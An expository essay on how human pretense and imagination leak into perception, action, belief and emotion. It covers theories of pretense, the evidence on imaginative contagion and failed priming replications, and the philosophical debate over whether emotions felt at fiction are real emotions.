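# Imaginative Contagion and Emotion at Fiction: How Far Human Pretense Leaks into Feeling and Action

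## How people keep pretense apart from belief

Pretense is acting or thinking as if something were so while knowing that it is not. A child who feeds a doll is pretending, and so is an actor who plays a murderer. Readers and filmgoers do something closely related when they follow a story they know is made up. What people pretend or imagine mostly stays inside the game or story, so theatre audiences do not call the police when they see a murder on stage. But people cry over characters who never existed, and a child may hesitate to approach a place where the child has just imagined something frightening. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain both how people keep pretense apart from belief and why the separation sometimes fails.

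The usual example is a pretend tea party, which the developmental psychologist Alan Leslie (1994) turned into an experiment. The child "fills" two toy cups from a bottle with tea, juice or another drink of their choice. The experimenter says "Watch this!", turns one cup upside down, shakes it for a second and puts it back beside the other, then asks the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups are empty throughout. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* reports that all ten two-year-olds chose the cup that had been turned over as the empty one and the other as the full one.

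Without being told, these children worked out that the upturned cup had lost its tea in the game, using what they knew about real liquids. Meanwhile they went on believing that both cups were empty, and a child in such a game does not expect the table to be wet. Part of what a child pretends can be true, since the child both pretends and believes that the upturned cup is empty. But the child knows that the larger story, in which there was tea, is false.

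To believe something is to take it to be true. To imagine something is to represent it as true without being committed to its truth, and pretense is usually imagining acted out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) gives two ways to distinguish imagining from belief. The first is that only belief aims at truth. The second is that they affect action differently. A man who believes that his pants are on fire will pour water on himself, while a man who only imagines it typically will not. Pretense also differs from error. Someone who jumps up after mistaking a shadow for a spider acts as if a spider were there, but is not pretending, because a pretender sees the actual situation correctly throughout.

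Mirroring is the tendency of events inside a pretense to follow the rules of the real world, so that a pretend cup "spills" when tipped. Quarantine is the separation that keeps pretended content from affecting what a person believes, feels and does outside the pretense. Leakage is any effect that pretended content still has outside the pretense.

### Three accounts of the separation

Keeping pretense apart from belief needs explaining, as Leslie (1987) showed in *Pretense and Representation* by asking what would happen if pretending worked like ordinary thinking. Suppose a toddler pretends that a shell is a cup by linking the mental symbol for cups to the shell, just as the symbol links to real cups. The symbol would then cover shells too, and each new game would blur it further. Before long the toddler could no longer pretend that a shell is a cup, because the toddler would believe it was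 one. Leslie calls this "representational abuse". Reasoning would suffer too, since a child who thought in the ordinary way that "this empty cup contains tea" could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it. A toddler who saw his mother talking into a banana and took it literally would also learn something false about bananas or about her.

Leslie's solution is decoupling, in which the mind copies an ordinary representation, such as *this is a banana*, and puts the copy into something like quotation marks. The quoted copy is not a claim about the world, just as a reporter who quotes a politician is not asserting what the politician said. The mind can rewrite the copy as "this banana is a telephone" while the original still guides perception and action. A complete pretend representation consists of an agent, the relation PRETEND, and the quoted content, as in *I PRETEND "this empty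 cup contains tea"*.

Decoupling would be of little use if children had to learn separate physical rules for their games. Leslie proposes that they use the knowledge they already have, but that a conclusion keeps the status of its premise, pretend or real. For example, a child who knows that upturning a cup of liquid wets whatever is underneath can infer that upturning a cup of pretend liquid makes whatever is underneath pretend-wet.

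- From the belief *the cup contains tea*, upturning the cup leads to the belief *the table is wet*.
- From the pretended "the cup contains tea", upturning the cup leads only to the pretended "the table is wet".

Mirroring and quarantine both follow. The inference runs as it would in earnest, and its result never gets out of the quotation marks.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe much the same separation in different terms in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, and explain the mechanism in more detail. Philosophers of mind often draw beliefs and desires as the contents of two boxes, where a "box" means a set of mental states that function alike, not necessarily a place in the brain. Nichols and Stich add a third, the Possible World Box. In a pretend tea party, the premise "we are having a tea party" goes into this box first. The mind then copies in everything the person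 believes, and a mechanism that ordinarily revises beliefs removes whatever conflicts with the premise. The ordinary inference mechanism works on what remains. It can do so because representations in the new box use the same "code" as beliefs, meaning that they have the same logical form and get their content in the same way.

People who pretend often add details that they could not have inferred from the premise and their beliefs about the world. When Nichols and Stich asked college students to act out a meal in a fancy restaurant, one diner wanted a sharper knife for his lamb chops, and the waiter brought him an imaginary two-handed Japanese sword. Nichols and Stich posit a further component, the Script Elaborator, to supply such details, though they explain little about how it works. In their view, people act out a pretense because they really want to behave roughly as someone would if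 its premise were true.

Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, treat Leslie's quotation marks and the separate box as two notations for one idea. The two sides still disagree about what a child must understand. Leslie holds that a child who joins in when their mother talks to a banana must have a concept of pretending, which is a concept of a mental state. Nichols and Stich thought the child only had to see that the mother was behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Ori Friedman and Leslie objected that, under this account, some ordinary behavior would count as pretense and many cases that toddlers recognize easily would not. Stich and Tarzia concede that the objection is persuasive and offer a revised account that still doesn't require the child to have a concept of a mental state. Both sides agree that people keep pretended content separate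 from belief but process it with the same inferential machinery, and this agreement matters more for the study of leakage than the dispute does.

Langland-Hassan rejects the common ground. In his single-attitude account, a pretender needs only ordinary beliefs and desires, and he tries to prove this by explaining each step of the tea party. The child notices the experimenter's knowing looks and exaggerated movements, concludes that a game has begun in which people act as they would at a tea party, and wants to play. The child believes that if the experimenter had poured tea into both cups, both would now be full. After the experimenter overturns the green cup, the child believes that if both had held tea, the green one would now be empty and the other full. When asked for the full cup, the child points to the other one because that is how to play the game.

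Every belief the child uses in this sequence is an ordinary one about what would have happened. The child never thinks *the other cup is full*, and none of these beliefs contradicts the belief that both cups are empty, so there is nothing to quarantine. A critic might reply that a person must first entertain a supposition somewhere in the mind to find out what would follow from it. Langland-Hassan answers that a supposition in a special box yields conclusions only if the person already has general beliefs about such situations, and that a person with those beliefs can consult them directly.

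The single-attitude account explains where two-year-olds point as well as its rivals do, and it uses fewer parts. It has more difficulty with feeling, and Langland-Hassan's paper leaves aside emotional responses to imagined scenes. He later extended the approach to fiction, and in *Commentary by Jonathan Gilmore on Explaining Imagination*, Gilmore illustrates the difficulty with Edith Wharton's novel *The House of Mirth*. Gilmore pities its heroine, Lily Bart, when society shuns her. The account has to explain that pity as a belief that Lily's suffering is part of the novel combined with a desire that it not be. Gilmore thinks this gets the content of the experience wrong. His worry is fair, because the pity is for Lily, whereas the belief and the desire are about a book. The tea party therefore cannot settle which account is right. Cases in which imagined content moves people are a better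 test, because there the accounts have different things to explain.

### When children learn to pretend

Children begin to separate pretense from belief early. Liao and Gendler (2011) report in their review, *Pretense and imagination*, that the first signs of make-believe often appear by 15 months, when a child may treat a piece of cloth as a bedtime pillow and giggle. Such play is widespread by 22 months. Between 24 and 28 months, most children can take full part in explicit games, pouring "tea" from an empty pot or giving a toy monkey an imaginary banana. By three, they can state some of the differences between real and pretend, such as that a child can see and pet a real dog but not a pretend one. By four, they can follow two games at once. If one player pretends that pebbles are apples and another pretends that they are plums, children this age know which player is baking an apple cake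 and which a plum cake.

Parents report pretense at younger ages than Leslie does, who puts its onset between 18 and 24 months. In a survey of 900 parents in the UK, the US, Australia and Canada (Medical Xpress, 2024), around half of children recognized other people's pretending by 13 months. The University of Bristol's *Pioneering research sheds light on how babies and young children understand the art of pretence* adds that around half of 12-month-olds already pretended regularly, and it counts drinking from an empty cup as an early form. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Leslie would not accept the empty cup without more evidence, since a baby who lifts a cup to its mouth may only be showing that it knows what cups are for. He looks for one of three things: an object that stands in for a different object, a property the child knows to be absent, or an object that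 is not there at all.

Other animals may share some part of this ability. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) found in three experiments that Kanzi could identify pretend objects. According to Scientific American, the design followed the children's tea party, with juice in place of tea. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris warned against equating this with what two-year-olds do, because they routinely invent their own pretense, while Kanzi only followed what people had set up.

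### Where the separation fails

Mirroring and quarantine are tendencies, and both have exceptions. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in "On the Relation between Pretense and Belief" (2003) that these exceptions are systematic.

Mirroring gives way to what she calls disparity. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* collects examples. Imagined content can be incoherent or incomplete, in that there may be no answer to how much pretend tea spilled. It can also provoke the wrong emotion by real-world standards, as when an audience finds the end of all human life funny. The students' restaurant game ended that way, with the diner laughing when the waiter swung his sword and announced that he had cut off the head of the other diner's imaginary companion.

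Contagion occurs when quarantine fails and imagining something affects how a person acts or perceives. Someone who has imagined a tiger in the kitchen may be reluctant to go in because the emotion carries over into behavior. After imagining sheep, a person may mistake a rock for a ram because sheep have become easier to "see". Gendler (2006) later collected more such cases in *Imaginative contagion* and suggested that they are more common than people had recognized.

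Nichols and Stich reproduce a transcript in which two four-year-olds, Val and Abe, are riding a pretend bus. When Val suggests that a monster is coming, Abe refuses to pretend that because it is "too scary", then cheerfully agrees to play mother and father. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Abe expected a monster. He was also speaking outside the game, since he was deciding what the game should be. On the natural reading, the mere prospect of imagining a monster affected what he was really willing to do. However, this is a single anecdote, and "too scary" may have been a polite way of turning down a dull idea.

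Leslie's account and Nichols and Stich's both make such cases unsurprising. For a game to mirror the world, the mind has to process "there is a tiger in the kitchen" in much the same way whether the person believes it or pretends it. Under Leslie's rule, inference keeps track of which content is pretended, but other processes may not. If fear, attention or learned association responds to the content alone, a pretended tiger will trigger some of the same responses as a believed one. (Gendler's notion of alief, an automatic response that does not depend on whether its trigger is real, is one attempt to describe such a process.) Even in principle, pretended content cannot be fully isolated from the rest of the mind, because Nichols and Stich's players must consult the Possible World Box to form real beliefs about how to act out the game.

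None of this fixes how much gets out. Each process could track the difference between pretended and believed content well or badly on its own, so a strong effect in one channel is poor evidence for an effect in another. The main channels are these:

- feeling, as in pity for a heroine or fear of a film monster;
- bodily response, such as a racing heart during a chase on screen;
- action, as when a person hangs back from the kitchen with the imagined tiger in it;
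- later belief, as when readers who meet a false statement in a story (one that Liao and Gendler cite is that most mental illness is contagious) become more inclined to accept it;
- habit, where repeated imagining changes what a person does automatically, an effect that athletes seek out when they practice a golf swing or a dart throw in their heads.

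## When imagining acts like perceiving or believing

In *Imaginative contagion*, Gendler uses "contagion" for any case in which merely imagining or pretending something has effects we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples come from visual imagery, motor imagery (imagining one's own movements), emotional responses to fiction, and social priming, in which exposure to an idea such as old age supposedly changes how people behave.

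Doggett explains in *Intuition, Imagination, and Philosophical Methodology*, a review of Gendler's collected essays, that Gendler later used these cases to argue that states other than belief have many of the same effects as belief, such as moving people to act and stirring their emotions. If so, philosophers cannot define belief simply as the state that has these effects. The argument depends on whether the cases are real and whether their effects are the kind that belief has.

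### What makes a case count

The word "merely" in Gendler's definition excludes cases in which the person ends up believing what they imagined. In what psychologists call imagination inflation, for example, someone who imagines having broken a window as a child may later grow more confident that it happened. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) treats this as an error about where an experience came from, and distinguishes it from cases in which people know, both at the time and afterwards, that they only imagined the event.

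Imagining can also give a person a good reason to believe something. In ordinary problem-solving, someone who wants to know whether a sofa will fit through a doorway may picture turning it on its side, conclude that it will fit, and start lifting. Fisher (2023), in *Self-Involving Imagination*, draws a similar line between two ways attitudes leak out of a game or story. People "export" an attitude when they judge that it suits the real world, whereas in contagion they acquire it without making that judgment. Fisher's example of contagion is an actor who hated the nasty person he was turning into during rehearsals.

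The definition has a weakness, since it relies on what "we would expect". Rivadulla-Duró argues that philosophers have the wrong expectations, and that imagining normally affects attitudes and behavior as part of how it works. If everyone came to agree with him, the same effects would no longer count as contagion, even though nothing about the mind would have changed. It is safer to ask what imagining does and whether it changes anything outside the imagining.

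Much of the evidence that imagining resembles perceiving does not show whether an imagined scene affects what a person goes on to see, do or believe. For example, when people visualize something, they activate some of the brain areas they use for seeing, including the first areas of the cortex to receive input from the eyes. This shows that imagining and seeing share machinery, but that machinery could handle both without one affecting the other, just as an accountant can use one calculator for real and hypothetical budgets without the hypothetical figures ending up in the accounts.

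### Imagined sights

Experiments on motion provide better evidence of leakage. After a person has watched a waterfall for a while, the rocks beside it seem to drift upward, because the neurons that respond to downward motion have adapted and now respond less than those that respond to upward motion. Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2010) tested whether imagined motion has the same effect by asking people to imagine movement in one direction and then judge real motion on a screen. The adaptation carried over to the real motion, and the researchers concluded that people can engage neurons tuned to a particular direction without seeing anything move.

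This counts as leakage because the effect outlasts the imagining and changes how a real thing looks. The leakage is very limited, though, since the aftereffect soon fades and doesn't give anyone a false belief about what they had been imagining.

Laeng and Sulutvedt (2014) found that people's pupils were narrower when they imagined something bright than when they imagined something dark. People can't narrow their pupils at will, so participants are unlikely to have produced the result by playing along. The response is bodily, but it lasts only as long as the image and has no known effect on what the person does next. It is closer to a visible effect of mechanisms that imagining shares with perceiving than to a failure of quarantine.

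Neither result helps much with the argument about belief. Gendler's definition covers effects of "perceiving or believing", and these are effects of perceiving. A man in a dark room may firmly believe that the sun is blazing outside, but we would not expect that belief to shrink his pupils or give him a motion aftereffect. The experiments show that imagining a sight can have effects like those of seeing it, but we need other evidence to tell whether imagining something can have effects like those of believing it.

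### Imagined movements and meals

Motor imagery has effects outside the imagining because it can improve real performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have studied mental practice in more than forty sports, and sports psychologists have shown that it works in areas ranging from table tennis to kayaking.

Ranganathan and colleagues (2004) found that imagined effort can even increase strength. For 12 weeks, eight volunteers spent 15 minutes a day, five days a week, imagining pushing their little finger sideways as hard as they could. Their finger strength rose by 35%, compared with 53% in a group that trained physically and no significant change in an untrained group. The researchers attributed the gain from imagined training to stronger signals from the brain to the muscle. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effect is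 large, and people cannot easily fake an increase in strength.

These volunteers wanted the effect, as athletes do, so "contagion" is an odd word for it. Leakage can be deliberate, though, and Fisher nevertheless includes the case of a smoker who pretends to dislike cigarettes until the dislike becomes real. The pretense changed a desire that the smoker's judgment alone had not changed. It did not persuade the smoker of anything, because they already thought it would be good not to want cigarettes.

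Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people who imagined eating 30 M&M's, one after another, then ate fewer from a real bowl than people who had imagined eating only three. People who imagined moving 30 M&M's into a bowl did not eat less afterwards, so merely thinking about the candy does not explain the effect. Morewedge and colleagues attributed it to habituation, the drop in appetite that comes with repeated bites of the same food. Since the participants knew they had eaten nothing, this is one of the clearest cases of imagined content changing a real action. It also goes against the common idea that imagining something makes a person want to do it.

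Imagined success may reduce effort in a similar way. Rivadulla-Duró cites an experiment by Kappes and Oettingen (2011) in which people led to fantasize about a good outcome put less energy into reaching it than people whose fantasies were neutral or more pessimistic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reportedly made a rule as a child not to fantasize about anything that might actually happen, because doing so made him lose the drive to bring it about. A year-long weight-loss program provides weaker evidence. Participants with low expectations and rosy fantasies had the poorest results, but people who were already struggling may have fantasized more.

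### The failure of social priming

Social priming studies once seemed to show that imagination could affect much more complicated behavior. In the best-known study, from *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996), students unscrambled sentences. Those whose sentences contained words associated with old age then walked more slowly down the hallway as they left. In another experiment in the same paper, people who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted the experimenter sooner and more often than those given words about politeness.

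Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog post with a new meta-analysis, follows what happened to the walking result. The original paper contained two versions of the study, each with only 30 participants. The groups differed by 1.04 standard deviations in one and 0.79 in the other. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, so a few words had apparently changed the students' walking speed a lot.

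Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the study with more people and measured speed objectively instead of with a hand-held stopwatch. They found no slowing. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and others to expect them to walk fast. The participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. The stopwatch readings matched the experimenters' expectations even more closely than the objective measurements did.

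Bargh replied that neither the experimenter in the original study nor the person timing the walk knew which group each student was in. If so, expectations probably do not explain the 1996 result, but the effect's disappearance in the larger study remains unexplained. Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. But Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people to choose suitable words for their Belgian participants, while the original researchers had never checked whether their students made the association.

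Two experiments published by Dijksterhuis and colleagues in 1998 had already included the same comparison and found differences of only 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. The researchers were mainly interested in a different effect and did not present this as a failed replication. Later studies found anything from no effect to large effects. Replication Index combined 15 tests from 12 studies and, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, estimated an average effect of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If that average is right, a study with 30 participants would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, and two such studies would have about a 4% chance of both being significant.

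The average effect of 0.42 comes from small studies, and including unpublished failures would probably lower it. Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data, are more informative. In Dai and colleagues' (2023) wider meta-analysis of priming, preregistered studies had an average effect of 0.02, which is practically zero.

"Professor" priming also failed to replicate. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg (1998) reported that people who had first thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people who had thought about soccer hooligans. In a 2018 replication that pooled results from 23 laboratories and nearly 4,500 participants, the two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points.

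The failure to replicate the walking study weakens Gendler's account less than it may seem to, because the students were not asked to imagine anything. They rearranged sentences containing words associated with old age, which is different from imagining being old. Even a successful replication would have shown only an effect of reading words, and extending that result to imagination would have required a further argument. Thinking about professors is a little closer to imagination, but it still isn't pretending to be a professor.

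Fisher describes an experiment that comes closer still, in which some participants imagined themselves as someone else. Participants saw a photograph of a professor and wrote about a day in his life, either from his point of view or objectively. Those who took his point of view then rated themselves as more analytical and intelligent. People who had taken a professor's perspective also did better on an analytic task than those who had taken a cheerleader's. But the self-ratings came straight after an exercise in thinking like a professor, so participants may have described themselves in the terms they had just been using. The better performance is more interesting, but Fisher tentatively attributes it to priming, and the much larger 2018 test of a similar idea found no effect. It would be unwise to rely much on this result until it has been replicated.

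### Is contagion still widespread?

Rivadulla-Duró collects enough other evidence to make a case for widespread contagion without any social priming. Some of it concerns judgments of probability. Carroll (1978) reported that voters who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the US presidential election thought his victory more likely than did voters who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A voter learns nothing about an election by picturing its result, so this looks like a real failure of quarantine. The usual explanation is that imagining an event once makes it easier to imagine again, and people judge an event to be more likely when it comes to mind easily. Anderson (1983) found that a similar change in expectations had not weakened after three days.

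Shidlovski and colleagues (2014) looked for a similar effect in reaction times. Participants followed a script to imagine picking up a playing card and seeing the four of diamonds. They later sorted sentences by pressing keys, and were faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than when they shared one with false sentences. They still acknowledged that the event had never happened. Part of the mind had apparently treated it as true, though a difference in reaction time doesn't show that people would speak or act differently.

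The most striking figures on action come from a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues. Some homeowners heard about the features of a cable television service, while others imagined themselves using it. Weeks later, when the company asked them to subscribe, 19.5% of the first group and 47.4% of the second signed up. Rivadulla-Duró takes this as evidence that imagining an action can work like having done it. A simpler possibility is that imagining the service helped homeowners judge whether they would enjoy it, which is a sensible way to decide and much like what the person with the sofa did. The study shows that imagining can change what people buy, but not that they bought against or without their own judgment.

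Treatment for phobias provides firmer evidence. In imaginal exposure, a patient who is afraid of dogs pictures meeting one, in detail and without being bitten, until the fear begins to subside. The patient feels real fear while doing this, despite knowing there is no dog in the room. After repeated sessions, the patient also becomes less afraid of real dogs. Rivadulla-Duró cites research in which visualizing the feared thing worked as well as encountering it. The patient gains no new evidence about dogs, since they decide how the imagined dog behaves. Many patients presumably already believed that most dogs were harmless, and that belief had not removed the fear.

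Imagined meetings with people may also change how someone feels about them. In experiments on "imagined contact", participants who pictured a friendly conversation with a member of another social group later expressed warmer attitudes toward that group. This finding should be treated with caution, because Klein and colleagues (2014) found only weak support for it when they repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples. More recent work focuses on individuals. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Your brain on imagination* describes a study in which imagining a positive encounter with someone made participants like that person more and changed how their brains stored information about them. Liking a particular person slightly more after imagining a pleasant encounter is also more believable than losing a prejudice after imagining one conversation.

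Much of this research has the same weaknesses that priming research had. The studies of elections and cable television are decades old, from a time when psychologists rarely preregistered their plans or published failures, so they deserve less confidence than their reported figures alone would justify. The experiments on perception and the clinical results are more secure, partly because participants can't easily adjust what the experiments measure to please an experimenter, and patients and therapists have a practical reason to check the clinical results.

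Rivadulla-Duró's evidence also comes almost entirely from people forming mental images outside any game or story. It is good evidence about imagining, but it is unclear how far it applies to pretense. A child playing shop or a reader following a plot may form few vivid images, and the game or story is a constant reminder that none of it is real.

A modest version of Gendler's claim holds up. Imagining often affects perception, the body and learned associations, and these effects are probably part of how the mind normally works. There is much less evidence that people pick up the traits or outlook of whoever they imagine. Fisher, who accepts that contagion happens, says that imagined attitudes "rarely, if ever, leak". In the later essay *Infectious Imagination*, Fisher adds that most people seldom find an imagined outlook returning days afterwards, although actors and role-players report it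 more often. This is largely compatible with Rivadulla-Duró's view, because Fisher mainly discusses character and attitudes, and Rivadulla-Duró images and associations.

The argument about belief can succeed even if contagion isn't widespread, as long as there are some solid cases in which imagining does what belief is supposed to do. The phobia treatment is a reasonable candidate, since imagining a dog first frightens the patient and then changes how they react to real dogs. Emotions at fiction would be a far more common example, because almost everyone who reads novels or watches films has felt something for an invented character, but philosophers disagree about whether those feelings are ordinary emotions.

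## Whether emotions at fiction are real emotions

Readers who pity Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, know that she never lived. The paradox of fiction is the puzzle of how they can pity her anyway. Philosophers usually state it as three claims, and Friend (2022), in *Emotion in Fiction*, gives a version much like this one:

- **The emotion claim:** people feel emotions toward fictional characters and events.
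- **The disbelief claim:** they do not believe that those characters and events exist.
- **The belief requirement:** to feel an emotion toward something, a person must believe that it exists.

Each claim sounds right, but they cannot all be true. If a reader pities Anna, the belief requirement implies that the reader believes Anna exists, while the disbelief claim implies that the reader does not. Any two of the claims are compatible, so dropping any one removes the contradiction, and philosophers have tried dropping each of them.

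Langland-Hassan (2020) points out in *Explaining Imagination* that the word "must" in the belief requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that pity without belief is impossible, or only that it is unreasonable. If it means unreasonable, the three claims do not strictly conflict, because people might be unreasonable whenever they cry over a novel. The claims conflict again if the emotion claim says that these emotions are rational as well as genuine, as the philosopher Mary Beth Willard words it.

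To judge how much pretense leaks, we need to decide whether emotions at fiction are real emotions. If a reader's tears express ordinary pity caused by a made-up story, then quarantine fails routinely. But if the pity is part of a game the reader is playing with the book, quarantine holds, because the pity stays within the pretense, like the pretend tea in a toy cup.

### Radford's charge of incoherence

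The modern debate began in 1975 with a pair of papers by the philosophers Colin Radford and Michael Weston, *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* Radford starts with cases outside fiction. If you read about a group of people's suffering and grieve for them, then learn that the account is false, you can't go on grieving, though you may be angry at having been fooled. If a man you are drinking with tells you a harrowing story about his sister, your distress goes when he admits that he has no sister. If an actor friend writhes and moans to show you how well he can imitate agony, you may applaud, but you will not cry. The feeling in such cases seems to depend on believing that someone has suffered or is likely to.

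Audiences cry when Mercutio, Romeo's friend, dies in a sword fight. Radford considers whether they are really moved, since they go on eating chocolates and murmur that the scene is marvelous, and decides that they are. A person can admire a play while being sad about a death in it. He also considers whether they are crying for real people who have suffered as Mercutio does. A story that resembled no real suffering would probably move no one, but the audience weeps for Mercutio, not for other young men who died in fights.

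Radford considers whether crying at fiction is just another case of crying about things that are not so. He describes a man whose sister Jean is about to fly to the United States. The man imagines a crash and their mother's grief, and feels tears coming. His wife calls this maudlin, though she would comfort him if Jean actually had cancer. Radford still finds the tears intelligible, because planes do sometimes crash. The man then weeps at how awful it would have been if Jean, who has six children, had been unable to have any. Radford can make sense of these tears only if the man imagines this so vividly that it seems real for a moment. Mercutio's death is even further from reality, because Mercutio never existed.

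Radford concludes that being moved by fiction, however natural, "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". He compares it to the little involuntary jump that tennis players often give when they see a shot heading into the net, as if to lift the ball over. They know that the jump cannot help, but for a moment they behave as if they believed it could. Radford denies that they are merely expressing frustration.

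On the view that emotions at fiction are real emotions, sadness for a character is ordinary sadness, felt by someone who knows that nobody has died. It is belief-discordant, meaning that it conflicts with what the person sincerely believes at that moment. This makes it a case of pretense leaking into feeling, and any count of such cases would have to include every time someone in a theatre cries for a character.

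Michael Weston replies in the second paper of the pair that Radford's examples are of the wrong sort. Someone who hears the story of the invented sister believes it and then learns that it is false, whereas someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* never believes the story. So grief at a play may not require belief, even if grief at a supposed report does. Weston adds that audiences adjust their feelings to Mercutio being a fictional character. For example, they don't feel ashamed of being too cowardly to save him, because fear is not what prevents them.

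This reply seriously weakens Radford's argument, since his everyday cases mostly involve deception. He gives a better case in a footnote. A man looks at a painting of a young soldier being killed, who is no one in particular, and says that he feels sorry for that young man. This seems very odd, but nobody finds it odd to feel sorry for a young man who is killed in a film. Existence cannot account for the difference, since neither young man exists. Radford wonders whether the response to the film seems sensible only because it is so common. Another explanation is that viewers have two hours to get to know the young man in the film but only a moment with the one in the painting.

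### Charles and the green slime

In "Fearing Fictions" (1978), Kendall Walton drew a different conclusion from similar observations. In his example, a man named Charles watches a horror film in which a green slime rushes toward the camera. His heart pounds, his muscles tense, he clutches his chair, and he shrieks. Charles says afterwards that he was terrified of the slime, but Walton denies that Charles feared it.

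Walton's model is a game that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* describes in his words. A father pretends to be a monster and lunges at his child, who runs screaming into the next room and then comes straight back for more. The child's legs really move, but only in the game is anyone fleeing a monster. Walton treats Charles's feelings in the same way:

1. The film makes it true in the game that a slime is approaching.
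2. Charles knows this, so he has a real belief about what is true in the game.
3. That belief produces quasi-fear, a state with the pounding heart and the sensations of fear.
4. Because the quasi-fear comes from that belief, it is true in the game that Charles is afraid of the slime.

The theory also explains why a familiar story can still be exciting. A child who has heard *Jack and the Beanstalk* many times knows that Jack will escape, but in the game she does not know it, and her suspense is part of the game.

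Many critics mistook "quasi-fear" for put-on fear. Noël Carroll objected that he could not have chosen to remain unmoved by *The Exorcist*, and that he could not have made an inept film such as *The Brain from Planet Arous* frightening, however hard he tried to make believe. Neither point counts against Walton's view, because a film can cause quasi-fear whether or not the viewer wants it, just as a father can make a child's heart race. As Alex Neill replied on Walton's behalf, Charles has actual feelings and sensations, and the only question is whether they amount to fear of the slime. Glenn Hartz gives an example that is harder for Walton, in which a father whose daughter has dragged him to a tear-jerker finds it artless, can't wait for it to end, and cries anyway. Walton would have to say that the father joined the game of make-believe just by following the plot.

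Walton's reasons for denying that Charles is afraid changed over time. In 1978 he appealed to the common-sense view that fear involves believing one is in danger. By 1990 he had accepted exceptions. *How Emotions About Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior* (Scarantino, 2026) describes them in detail. A rabid dog attacked Frances when she was a child, and she is afraid of gentle old Fido even though she lets her own children play with him. Aaron is afraid of flying, although he believes it is safe. Walton grants that both feel real fear, because both are moved to act. Frances runs away, and Aaron has to fight the urge to get off the plane. Charles, however, has no inclination to leave the theater or call the police. In Walton's later view, a state that doesn't motivate a person to avoid something cannot be fear of it.

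Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion without appealing to the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* attributes to Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft a simulation theory, in which audiences run their ordinary mental processes "offline", disconnected from the behavior they normally produce. On this theory, the result feels like an emotion but is an imaginative counterpart of one.

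For Walton, Charles's feeling occurs within the pretense. Leakage begins when an effect extends beyond the game. In Walton's examples, a child who sees the film may start to wonder whether slimes are real and have nightmares for days, and a man with a weak heart may fear that the film will give him a heart attack. These are ordinary fears of real or suspected dangers, so a count of leakage on Walton's terms would include the nightmares but not the shriek. However, his view fits the feeling better than the bodily response, because Charles's pulse actually rises, and the rise can be measured without deciding whether it belongs to the game.

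### Illusion and mere thought

Another way out of the paradox is to drop the disbelief claim. Perhaps people absorbed in a play forget that it is a play, or suspend their disbelief. Radford answers that this "turns adults into children". At their first pantomime, young children are truly terrified when the giant comes for Jack. They shout warnings, and the bolder ones try to climb onto the stage. Adults at *Romeo and Juliet* do not, though they would if they thought someone was about to be killed. Dimmed lights and good acting help them stop dwelling on the fact that it is a play, but they remain aware of it even at the most moving moments.

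Even small children can be upset by a story without being under an illusion. When Willard tried to calm her four-year-old son during a tense film by whispering that it wasn't real, he replied scornfully that he knew that. Hartz defends a subtler version of the illusion theory, in which images on a screen automatically produce unconscious beliefs that contradict what the viewer would say. This explains how a film can make adrenaline flow in someone who knows it isn't real, but not why the hidden belief triggers adrenaline without making the viewer run away.

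If audiences forgot that they were watching fiction, they would be mistaken, like someone who jumps at a shadow. Their tears would not be leakage from pretense, because they would no longer be pretending. The hidden beliefs that Hartz proposes would be a serious kind of leakage, because the story's content would have reached the audience's beliefs.

Peter Lamarque (1981) and Carroll accept that readers don't believe fictional events are real, but deny that emotion requires belief. In their thought theory, having something vividly in mind is enough to produce an emotion. Lamarque says that he can be frightened by the thought of being stranded on a distant planet, or of being a monarch deposed in a coup, without supposing that either could happen to him. A good novel gives the reader detailed thoughts about Anna Karenina, and these move the reader to pity.

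Critics of the thought theory have asked what Charles is afraid of, since, as Walton pointed out, he does not treat his thoughts as dangerous or try to get away from them. But the theory doesn't have to make the thought the object of the fear. Scarantino observes that someone who sees a lion fears the lion, not the visual experience of it, and that the same is true of a lion in a film. Similarly, Charles has the slime in mind through his thought, but he fears the slime itself.

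Langland-Hassan's better objection is that Lamarque assumes in his examples what he needs to prove. The examples show that thoughts can stir people up, which nobody had denied. But Walton would say that a professor who shudders at the thought of losing a throne feels only quasi-fear, and Radford said that such fear is absurd because a thought cannot hurt anyone.

Some philosophers have suggested that Charles is merely startled by a sudden movement toward the camera, which requires no belief or thought about the slime. This may be right about the slime, but it doesn't explain why readers pity Anna Karenina. Teroni distinguishes terror at a monster on the screen from fear *for* a character. He calls the first a "blob-emotion", a direct reaction to a narrow range of stimuli, and argues that such reactions are not irrational. Fear for a character responds to evidence about what is happening in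 the story, so a viewer who stops worrying when the heroine reaches safety is being rational.

On the thought theory, feeling for a character is still a leak in the broad sense, since merely entertaining a thought produces an ordinary emotion. But the leak is not belief-discordant, because if pity does not require belief, knowing that Anna is invented does not conflict with pitying her.

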